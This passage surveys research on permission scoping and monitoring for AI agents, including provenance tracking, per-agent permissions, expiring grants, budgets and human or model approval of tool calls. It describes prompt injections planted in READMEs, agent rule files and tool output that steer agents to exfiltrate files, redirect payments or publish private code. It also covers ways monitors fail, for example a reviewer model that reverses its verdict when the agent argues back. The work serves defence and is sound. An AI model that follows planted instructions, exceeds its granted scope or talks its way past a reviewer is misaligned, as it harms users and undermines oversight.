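Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The email's text has to come from the page, but the recipient's address should come from the user. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show the limits of judging a tool call as a whole.

| | Source of the recipient | Source of the text |
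|---|---|---|
| Email the user wants | User | Web page |
| Attack | Web page | Web page |

A monitor that checks only whether any part of a call came from an untrusted source must treat both emails alike, because both contain something from the web page. If it blocks them, it refuses correct work, and if it allows them, the attack succeeds. Fan and colleagues prove that every monitor of this type must make one of these mistakes.

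The proof doesn't cover monitors that check the values themselves. A monitor with a list of permitted recipients would also distinguish the two emails. Checking origins avoids the need to write such a list, because one rule covers whichever recipient the user names.

Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles. A recipient, web address or file path is usually a "target", and the body of a message is "content". The other roles cover commands, credentials, the selection of objects, and settings that change a tool's behaviour. Each value also has a trust level:

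trusted constant > user's request > tool output > external content.

PACT allows a call only if every value meets the minimum level for its role. By default, a target must come from the user or a more trusted source, while content can come from anywhere. If the agent combines values *a* and *b*, the result has

trust = min(trust(*a*), trust(*b*)),

and PACT keeps a record of both sources. A summary that mixes the user's words with text from a web page therefore still counts as external.

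The record of sources matters when a value passes through several tools. One tool might reformat an address from a web page and return it as ordinary tool output, which is trusted more than web content. In a controlled test, PACT blocked 100% of attacks with the record of earlier sources and 80% without it.

The researchers first tested the idea on 17 constructed cases, nine legitimate and eight malicious, in which PACT was given the true origin of every value. PACT allowed all nine legitimate actions and blocked all eight attacks. The rules of CaMeL, a system that separates planning from the processing of untrusted data, also blocked all eight attacks, but they blocked six of the nine legitimate actions too. The cases were built around the distinction that PACT checks, and the comparison used a reimplementation of CaMeL's rules instead of the complete system. The test is therefore better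 evidence for the logic of the argument than for performance in practice.

### FORGE and the FIDES policy

A larger experiment compares rules about where each argument came from with a coarser rule about everything the agent has read. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. FORGE checks each action before it runs against rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language.

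The coarser policy comes from FIDES, an earlier system that tracks how information flows through an agent. Under this policy, an agent may not take a consequential action once its context contains untrusted content, and it may not send confidential content to a destination that isn't cleared to receive it. If the README counted as untrusted, the agent couldn't edit `fees.py` after reading it.

FORGE's finer "provenance" policy checks the action and its arguments:

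- The destination must come from the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source.
- The user's request must ask for that kind of effect, such as deleting something.
- The specific target must come from the user or the operator's records, or match a choice the user described.

The last condition lets a user ask the agent to delete the largest file without naming it. FORGE identifies that file from the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. After the agent deletes it, a new listing would make the next-largest file eligible, so Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that blocks the action if any listing in the agent's context shows a different file as the largest.

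As an exception for web pages, an agent that the user has asked to browse may open an address from untrusted text as long as the address carries no data from the agent's context. The coding agent could then follow a README link to the documentation, which PACT's default rule for targets would block. It could also open a page on the attacker's host, but it could not include a file's contents in the address.

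The researchers tested both policies with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office tasks and plants instructions in the tools' output. They ran the benchmark five times for each configuration, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs each time. Every configuration below except the undefended agent also repeats the user's request after each batch of tool output, which makes the model less likely to follow planted text.

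| Configuration | Ordinary tasks completed | User's tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.0% | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| Repeated request | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Repeated request and list of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Repeated request and FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Repeated request and provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

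The agent completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy as under the FIDES policy. The small difference in successful attacks comes largely from how AgentDojo counts them. In one Slack task, the benchmark counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts it, even if FORGE blocks every call. Without these cases, the attack success rates were 0.2% for the provenance policy and 0.3% for the FIDES policy. The remaining successes, such as recommending an attacker's hotel, were all in the agent's written answers, which FORGE doesn't check.

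The completion rate for ordinary tasks was still 21 percentage points lower under the finer policy than with the repeated request alone. It was also 11 points lower than with a list of permitted tools, which a model chose for each task from the user's request, but that list let through more than three times as many attacks as the finer policy. Whether a finer scope appears to increase task completion therefore depends on which coarse permission it replaces.

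Refusals were common even without an attack. The provenance policy refused at least one action in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent still completed the task in 36 of those runs. The FIDES policy refused at least one action in 287 runs, and the agent completed the task in only ten of them. Some of these refusals may have stopped mistakes by the agent, so they may not all be false denials.

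The experiment tests only FIDES's policy. The full system can also hide untrusted tool results from the planner and reveal them selectively, which might let the agent complete more tasks.

Fan and colleagues also ran a version of FIDES on AgentDojo and got very different results. With GPT-4o mini, the agent completed 55.7% of ordinary tasks, close to the 59.8% it completed with no defence, and it blocked no more attacks than it did without one. The two papers used different models and implementations, so their results don't show how much FIDES itself reduces task completion.

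The more useful comparison in that experiment is between PACT and CaMeL. On three of the five models, both blocked every attack, and PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more ordinary tasks than CaMeL. With GPT-4o mini, for instance, PACT completed 46.4% and CaMeL 30.9%. The experiment is a more realistic test than the 17 constructed cases because PACT inferred the roles and origins automatically.

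The results are weaker evidence about security, because there were only 27 injection tasks and the undefended agents already resisted between 24 and 26 of them. For the other two models, the paper reports PACT's security as 96.3% in the text and 100% in the results table, a difference of one injection task.

### Separate permissions for each agent

Separate permissions for the patcher and the runner distinguish between two agents that propose the same edit, which the origin of an argument doesn't do. Bouras and colleagues used CapScope in a 300-run experiment to test whether this separation helps.

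The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug and failing tests. Two of the bugs were in files called `fees.py`. The researchers planted instructions for the agent to run a utility in the project or write to one of its files. These actions might be reasonable in other maintenance work, but the repair didn't need them. Each left a marker that the researchers could detect afterwards.

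The instruction appeared in one of five places: the README, an instruction file called `AGENTS.md`, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions for agents), a source code comment, or the test output. Every run used the same model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and the same four agents: an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests.

The four policies differed in how they limited those agents:

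- Ambient authority imposed no further limits.
- A fixed policy blocked familiar hazards, such as reading private keys or running `curl`.
- A shared task policy listed what the particular repair needed and gave every agent the same permissions.
- CapScope set a similar limit for the task but gave each agent only part of it.

With five projects, five places for the instruction and three trials of each combination, there were 75 runs per policy.

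| Policy | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Shared task policy | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy made almost no difference, because the planted actions didn't resemble the hazards on its list. A shared policy that limited all agents to the permissions needed for the task prevented some attacks, but the repair required writing to source files, so the policy had to let every agent write to them. CapScope could withhold that permission from the agents that only ran tests. Attacks through test output took effect in 4 of 15 runs under the shared policy and in none under CapScope.

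All three successful attacks under CapScope came through `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads automatically. The orchestrator normally reads this file while inspecting the project, so a planted instruction there can affect how it delegates the work. Under the shared policy, 11 of 15 attacks using the same file succeeded.

CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy and four fewer than ambient authority. The second difference is small enough to be chance. Its seven failures had three causes:

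- In two runs, the initial prediction of what the task needed left out permission to write to the source file. CapScope then refused the patcher's correct edit.
- In two runs, the runner proposed the right edit but had no permission to make it, and the orchestrator didn't pass the job to an agent that did.
- In three runs, the tests passed by the end, but the session had reached its 15-minute limit, so the researchers counted it as a failure.

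Only the first two failures came from a scope that was too narrow for the whole task. The runner's refused edits are a drawback of dividing permissions between agents. Refusing them was correct, since the patcher could have made the same change, but the division works only if the agents hand work over properly.

CapScope's mean run time was more than twice that of ambient authority. CapScope's median was 208 seconds, so a few very slow runs, including five that reached the time limit, account for much of the increase. Agents often repeated the planted action after CapScope refused it, and each attempt required another response from the model. Creating permissions for each sub-agent may also have added time, but the experiment didn't separate these causes. Bouras and colleagues suggest that a person could stop the repeated attempts after the first refusal, but they didn't test this.

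The fall from 33 successful attacks to three is too large to dismiss as chance, but it is less clear how far it would carry over to other work. The five repairs were small, and the initial prediction may omit more permissions for large changes that take hours and involve many files. A different model might also follow fewer planted instructions or delegate more reliably.

### Measuring the authority that remains

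Attack counts can miss excess authority, because an agent may never propose a harmful call that its permissions would allow. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this authority by submitting harmful calls directly to the permission system.

One example comes from AgentDojo. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing scheduled payment 7 to a new amount. The agent also encounters a planted instruction to redirect payment 6 to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so permission to use it covers both.

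Ajar follows the benchmark's own solution to a task and stops before each step. At each stop, it offers the permission system calls that the task requires and calls that it doesn't. The unnecessary calls might use another tool, the wrong payment or the attacker's account. Each has a weight, *w*, based on the harm it could do:

| Type of unnecessary call | Weight |
|---|---|
| A reversible action or read that affects only the user | 1 |
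| A reversible action that affects someone else | 3 |
| An irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
| An irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

The measure of excess authority, which the paper calls over-privilege leakage, is

leakage = (total *w* of unnecessary calls allowed) / (total *w* of unnecessary calls offered).

Suppose Ajar offered two unnecessary calls during the fee repair, one that reads an unrelated file (weight 1) and one that uploads a file to an outside host (weight 27). A policy that allowed only the read would score 1/28, or about 0.04, while one that allowed only the upload would score 27/28, or about 0.96.

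A system that refuses everything has zero leakage, so Ajar also measures the share of required calls that the system allows. Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and applied them to five systems:

- Progent writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and updates it as results arrive.
- AC4A writes an access policy once, before the task begins.
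- CaMeL tracks where the data in a call came from.
- Permission Assistant uses a model to judge each call against the user's request.
- Claude Code's Auto Mode also judges each call with a model.

They compared these systems with two simple reference points. One allows any call to the tools the task requires, whatever the arguments. The other, called an oracle, allows only calls with the exact arguments in the benchmark's solution. In the results below, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 made the permission decisions or wrote the policies.

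| System or reference point | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Tasks completed without the system | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tool names | 0.355 | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode | 0.301 | Not available | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
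| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Exact-argument oracle | 0.002 | 91% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five systems left less excess authority than a list of tool names did. But even the oracle allowed every required call in only 71 of the 92 tasks where Ajar could check this. Exact arguments gave the tightest permissions but blocked some correct work.

Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, yet the agent completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. Utility loss doesn't predict leakage because a task fails when the system refuses a call the task needs, while leakage counts only allowed calls that the task doesn't need. For example, two policies for the fee repair could allow the same unnecessary writes throughout `src/`, but one could also refuse `pytest`. Both would have the same leakage, even though the one that refuses `pytest` would prevent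 the agent from testing its correction.

The share of required calls that a system allows doesn't predict utility well either. Permission Assistant allowed more of them than Progent but completed fewer tasks. A single refusal can end a task if every later step depends on the refused call, but an agent can sometimes work around several other refusals.

A system can also reduce leakage by refusing too much. Ajar tests both the calls a task strictly requires and other calls the agent is entitled to make along the way, such as reading the same information in a different order. Across both groups, CaMeL refused 41.5% of the calls and Permission Assistant refused 8.8%, although their leakage was similar. Some of CaMeL's reduction in leakage therefore came from refusing legitimate work.

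Narrower permissions don't always have this drawback. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its policy during a task, its leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161. The share of required calls it allowed fell only slightly, from 90.2% to 88.8%. The updates had mainly removed authority that the tasks didn't need.

Small differences in leakage aren't meaningful. AC4A's score ranged from 0.096 to 0.136 in three identical runs, because the model wrote a different policy each time. AgentDojo's own checks also confirm only 27% of the labels for whether a task needs a call. The rest depend on Ajar's rules, which count a call as unnecessary if it reaches the right result with a tool that isn't in the benchmark's solution. Auto Mode's result is less comparable, since Ajar could score it only on calls its agent didn't refuse to make.

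### When a finer rule only moves the error

A finer scope improves both security and usefulness when wanted and unwanted calls differ in a way the harness can reliably detect. The user's choice of recipient distinguishes the two emails, and the calling agent's identity distinguishes the patcher's edit from the runner's. If the harness misidentifies that difference, it may improve security or usefulness at the expense of the other.

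Fan and colleagues showed this by giving PACT the wrong roles in a controlled test. With the correct roles, it allowed all legitimate actions and blocked all attacks. When it treated every target as content, it still allowed all legitimate actions but blocked only 40% of attacks. When it treated all content as targets, it blocked every attack but allowed only 40% of legitimate actions.

| Error in the roles | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks blocked |
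|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of roles wrong at random | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Every target treated as content | 100% | 40% |
| All content treated as targets | 40% | 100% |

Random errors did less damage than systematic ones, but still reduced both measures. Such errors are likely in practice, because the meaning of an argument isn't always clear from its name. For example, `query` may contain a harmless search in one tool and a command that changes a database in another. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's automatic process correctly assigned 87.1% of roles and identified 77.4% of origins.

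Careful setup may reduce the errors. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools and rules that took 75 minutes to prepare, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false denials could still be up to 1.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about a fifth of 20-call tasks would fail if false denials were independent and each one ended its task.

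A policy that correctly tracks where information came from may still allow the wrong action. In three attacked runs, Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE's provenance policy let the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris instead of one that met the user's price limit and had the highest rating. The dates came from the user's request, and the hotel came from a trusted catalogue. FORGE would have needed another rule to compare the agent's choice with the user's criteria. These errors didn't occur when the harness repeated the user's request to the model, so in this case a reminder prevented a mistake that the finer policy allowed.

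The choice of model affects the quality of the permissions as well as the agent's behaviour. When Sharma and colleagues kept Permission Assistant's fine-grained method but replaced Sonnet 5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, the system became less secure and less useful. Leakage rose from 0.081 to 0.129, and the share of required calls allowed fell from 96.1% to 82.2%.

Newer models can also make the security benefits harder to measure. In AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues' attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time against an undefended agent using the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tried another of the benchmark's attacks on a newer agent, and it failed even without a defence. An attack that fails without a defence can't show which permission system is tighter, but a better attack could still use the extra authority the looser one grants.

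## Can permission be widened during a task and then withdrawn?

Halfway through the fee repair, the agent finds that part of the bug is in `src/currency.py`, where a function called by `fees.py` rounds amounts too early. The agent must edit both files, but its grant lets it write only to `fees.py`. The developer could have allowed writes throughout `src/` from the start, but a planted instruction could then have led the agent to change any file there at any point in the task. Alternatively, the harness could add write permission for `src/currency.py` when the agent needs it and remove it afterwards.

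### Requesting `src/currency.py`

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that opens and closes permissions as a coding task proceeds. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, the extra permissions it may request, the events that end each extra permission, and the actions that PORTICO must always refuse.

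A contract for the fee repair might let the agent request permission to read and write `src/currency.py` until the tests pass. The task would then run as follows.

| Event | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts | Lets the agent edit `fees.py` and run `pytest` |
| The agent requests `src/currency.py` | Issues a grant, which the agent can use from its next turn |
| The agent edits `src/currency.py` | Allows the edit |
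| The tests pass | Closes the grant |
| The agent tries to edit `src/currency.py` again | Refuses |
| The agent requests access to the README's host | Refuses, because the contract has no rule for it |

Issuing the grant gives the agent handles without accessing the file. Handles are opaque references that the file tools accept in place of a path. For each handle, PORTICO records the task, the file, the permitted effect and an epoch, which identifies the period for which the handle is valid. Closing the grant ends the epoch. The agent may still have the path and the old handle, but neither will open the file.

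The agent can only select rules that are already in the contract. If a good enough explanation could create a permission, the README could supply one. PORTICO therefore treats the model's stated reason as advice only. It looks for a rule that matches the requested file and effect, and checks the current phase of the task in its own records.

PORTICO also requires a trusted event to close a grant. The event must be the result of a test run that PORTICO launched itself, a change of phase in the workflow software, or a decision that a person makes through an authenticated interface. The model's statement that the work is complete doesn't close the grant. The agent can't reopen a closed grant just by asking again, because that requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval.

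The contract's author still has to foresee that the repair might involve `src/currency.py`. Without a rule for that file, PORTICO would refuse the request as it refuses the README's host. A misled agent could also keep a grant open by leaving the tests failing until the phase or the run ended. Closing a grant doesn't remove from the agent's context what it has already read, so expiry protects a file from later changes better than it keeps the file's contents secret.

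If a harness runs several calls at once, an edit that starts just before the tests pass could finish just after. PORTICO's test harness handled requests one at a time, but a parallel harness would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect.

### How much work the grants recovered

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO with Qwen3-Coder 30B on 37 coding tasks, many of which needed something outside the initial permissions. Each task ran five times under each policy. The static allowlist offered the same tools for every task, with basic path restrictions.

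| Policy | Runs completed | Runs that stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|
| PORTICO's initial permissions only | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO with grants | 161 of 185 (87%) | 100% |
| Static allowlist | 180 of 185 (97%) | 92% |

Grants recovered most of the work that the narrow initial permissions had blocked, but PORTICO still completed 19 fewer runs than the allowlist. The perfect scope scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO allowed and what counted as in scope.

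Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, so it also helps to compare results by task. PORTICO completed 31 of the 37 tasks in all five runs, two in only some, and four in none, while the allowlist completed 36 every time. The four repeated failures under PORTICO suggest a persistent obstacle rather than bad luck.

Santos-Grueiro sorts 80 unsuccessful runs by cause. PORTICO failed in only 24 runs on this set of tasks, so the 80 must include other runs, and the share of each cause among them is only a rough guide to why the 24 failed.

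| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| PORTICO blocked harmless reads or writes in tasks with hostile content | 30 |
| The grant covered too little | 20 |
| The contract had no suitable rule, for example for creating a helper file | 15 |
| The model behaved inconsistently | 15 |

A better contract could fix the 35 failures caused by narrow grants and missing rules. Santos-Grueiro recommends widening the rule that fell short instead of the permissions for the whole task. Some of the inconsistent runs succeeded when he repeated them, so the policy wasn't always the cause.

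### What withdrawal prevents and what it costs

To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same points but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs and stayed in scope. When the agent tried to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other version permitted all ten.

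In six further cases, the model received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter Git data or contact a simulated host. Again, PORTICO blocked all six actions, and the version without withdrawal carried them all out.

These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission in ordinary work, because the tests deliberately included the misuse.

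Withdrawal can also block correct work. In one set of tests on real Python projects, PORTICO and the version without withdrawal both completed all 14 tasks. In a supplementary set with other models and setups, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and setup, compared with all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to grants that closed too early, contracts with no trusted way to renew them, and models that didn't ask for a new grant. In the fee repair, for example, the grant might close when the tests pass, just before the agent notices a second rounding error in `src/currency.py`.

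PORTICO also removes expired options from the list of actions the model can see, but this didn't reliably reduce the number of forbidden actions the model proposed. In one group of tests, PORTICO blocked 67 proposals, compared with 84 when the model saw a broader list under the same rules. In another group, it blocked 48, compared with 39 with the broader list.

### Charging for permission by the minute

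Under PORTICO, an agent can hold a permission without charge until the grant closes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes charging the agent for every minute it holds extra authority.

The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can lease others from a set its owner has chosen. Each lease, unlike the baseline permissions, draws on a budget that refills over time. The permission ends when the lease expires, the agent gives it up or the budget runs out. The harness shows the agent how much of the budget each lease uses, so that it can choose a way to do the work that uses less. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions, however much budget remains.

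If the agent holds extra permissions 1, 2 and so on, the cost per minute is

ρ = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …).

- *w* is the power of a permission. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently.
- *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination.

The combination in their example has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something external. If φ is the fraction of these that the session already has, then

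*s* = 1/(1 − φ).

With one part, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The ceiling refuses any request that would add the last one.

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted input, so *s* starts at 1.5. Permission to read the code counts for 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds the second part of the combination and raises *s* to 3. Reading and writing together then count for 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute.

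The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write permission for six minutes to fix it. Because this is its second request, *h* for the write permission is about 1.22, and the combined rate is about 14 instead of 12. The total is

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

If the agent requested both permissions at the outset and held them for 20 minutes, the total would be 240. Most of the reduction comes from giving the permissions up early. If the agent had requested both at the outset but released them after the same 12 minutes, the total would have been 144.

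In a second example, a prompt injection tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository per minute, and its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. After eight repositories, the budget can't cover a ninth. The owner then sees a single request for 22 more repositories, although the task was to summarise public issues. This is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

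The ceiling stops the leak in this example. The session already has untrusted input and sensitive data, so the harness blocks the agent from writing to a public repository. It keeps blocking these writes after the read permissions expire, because the private code may still be in the agent's context. The ceiling could also block legitimate work. For example, if the billing library were private and a web request counted as a way to send data out, the agent couldn't look up the documentation after reading the code and the README.

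Nobody has yet tested the proposal with a real agent. Parkinson and colleagues produced both examples with a short simulation, using settings they chose to make the model's behaviour visible. Their main open question is whether agents would respond to the costs. An agent might ignore them, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished.

The budget would limit the agent's total extra authority even if the agent made no effort to save units, provided that every permission went through the issuing system. But the limit is loose. The example budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute, so an agent could use up to 900 in an hour. At the lowest possible rate, that is enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour. A deletion that takes nine seconds, like the one at PocketOS, would use almost none of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that the ceiling forbid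 actions whose misuse nobody can undo, or that a person approve each one.

### How people respond to approval prompts

A person can approve access that nobody foresaw the agent would need. If the contract has no rule for `src/currency.py`, the developer can look at the rounding function and decide whether the agent should change it. This works only if the developer reads the request carefully.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to be more critical of a whole plan than of a single command.

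Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late results come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see it. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

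Some evidence from code review points the same way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% as reviewers gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about all code. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality. Reviewing finished code also differs from approving an action before it happens.

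Prompts often give people too little information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had approved all actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. A request to run `pytest` has the same problem, however carefully the developer reads it.

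Experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than supervising less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works well for a long edit that is going wrong, but it would rarely stop an action that finishes in seconds.

### A second model as the reviewer

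Using a second model to review calls avoids the fatigue people develop from approval prompts, but it adds cost and the model makes its own mistakes. In L3M's reviews, the second model also reads the agent's reason for the call and may suggest a safer tool. The agent can then keep the call, switch to another tool or withdraw the call. If it keeps a call that the reviewer considers unsafe, it must justify the choice, and the reviewer judges the call again before the disagreement goes to a person.

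Eisenach and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review the shell calls that Claude Opus 5 made on their 37 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Outcome | Share of reviewed calls |
|---|---|
| The reviewer judged the call safe in the end | About 90% |
| The agent switched to a tool with undoable or bounded effects | About 6% |
| The agent withdrew the call | About 2% |
| The disagreement went to a person | 2.4% |

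No one was present to settle the disagreements, so Eisenach and colleagues ran the tasks once with every disputed call approved and once with every disputed call refused. The agent solved 40.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when disputed calls were approved and 43.2% when they were refused, compared with 41.7% without review. These differences are too small to be significant. Each review took a median of 8.6 seconds and about 2.6 additional model calls, which accounts for the roughly 85% rise in model calls.

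A developer would therefore see about one prompt for every 40 shell calls. It is less clear whether the review made those calls safer. The reviewer initially approved about two thirds of them, and when the agent defended a rejected call, the reviewer changed its verdict about nine times in ten. Many of the rejections may have been false alarms on ordinary tasks, but a misled agent could also write a convincing defence, and the benchmark doesn't test that.

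Claude Code's auto mode prevents this kind of persuasion by hiding the agent's explanations and the tools' results from the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If the README led the agent to upload a file, the classifier would see an upload that the developer never requested, but not the planted text.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' normal work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

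In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier. In the fee repair, a developer who approved one edit to `src/currency.py` might not want the agent to rewrite the whole file, but a reviewer could treat that approval as covering the rewrite too.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. Those figures don't measure how often either would refuse harmless commands. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls, the rate from employees' work, and the errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 calls would include at least one wrongful block. The agent can usually try another approach, and auto mode asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.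 If nobody is available, the session ends.

Auto mode left the most excess authority of the five systems that Sharma and colleagues tested, so a system with a good record of blocking obviously dangerous commands can still leave broad permissions in place.

### Asking once or asking every time

An approval can cover a single call or last for the rest of the task or longer. A lasting approval saves the developer from repeated prompts but also covers later calls that nobody has seen. Asking every time lets the developer check each call, but in Anthropic's experiment the chance of catching a harmful one fell to about 5% after many prompts. Repeated prompts about harmless calls may also make the developer less attentive to a harmful one.

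Lasting approvals tend to be much broader than a single task requires. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule that allowed every command, and another 43% had one that allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter can run whatever code the agent writes, so the two kinds of rule have nearly the same effect.

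A history of approvals is also weak evidence of what someone wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that harnesses not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach. Otherwise, a developer who rejects one upload may be asked to approve the same upload through a different tool.

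Rules that users set in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer excessive actions than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. That result favours asking at the time of the action, but the experiment compared methods of control, so it doesn't show how long an approval should last.

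A lasting approval can be made safer by tying it to exactly what the person saw. L3M lets a developer approve a Makefile, a file of build commands, and stores a hash of that file and the scripts it calls. The agent can run the commands again without another prompt, but any change to those files cancels the approval. This suits a stable build process better than the fee repair. If the hash also covered `fees.py`, every attempted fix would cancel the approval for running the tests.

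NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends letting the agent write in its workspace without asking, except to configuration files. Each action that would break the agent's isolation, such as opening a connection outside the permitted list, should need its own approval. Some files, including the agent's own configuration, should be off limits to the agent even with approval, so a person has to change them by hand.

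A similar division would work for the fee repair, with a tighter limit on writes:

| Action | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `src/currency.py` | Once, until the tests pass | The developer can review and undo the edits |
| Run `pytest` in a sandbox with no network | None | A prompt wouldn't show what the tested code does |
| Contact a host that isn't on the list | Every time | Nobody can take back data once it has left |
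| Change the agent's own permissions | Not available through a prompt | One mistaken approval could remove the other limits |

Under this arrangement, the developer would see one prompt for `src/currency.py` and a second if the README led the agent to try to contact the outside host. The second prompt should name the host and the file the agent is trying to send, and the harness should take both from the call rather than from the agent's explanation.

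## Who chooses the scope, and is there one smallest set of permissions?

The grant for the fee repair lets the agent read the repository, edit `src/billing/fees.py`, run `pytest` and contact one documentation site. The developer could write this list in advance as a policy, or choose permissions from a dialog when the agent asks for them. A model could predict the list from the request, or a company could compute it from its own rules and the developer's role. With any of these methods, there may be no single smallest list that lets the agent do the repair.

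### Written policies and AC4A

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) divides the work between an application's developer and its user. The developer arranges the application's resources in a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar, and defines actions such as read, write and create. A permission pairs an action with a place in the tree, so read access to June 2026 covers every day of that month.

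The application's developer also writes two functions. One takes a proposed call and returns the permissions it needs. The other subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and AC4A allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent with read access to June asks for events from 15 June to 15 July, read access to July remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that this is the permission to add.

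In AC4A, users can create permissions by hand or describe them in words for a model to translate. The system can also infer missing permissions and either wait for approval or add them automatically, in a mode called YOLO that Sharma and Grossman consider insecure.

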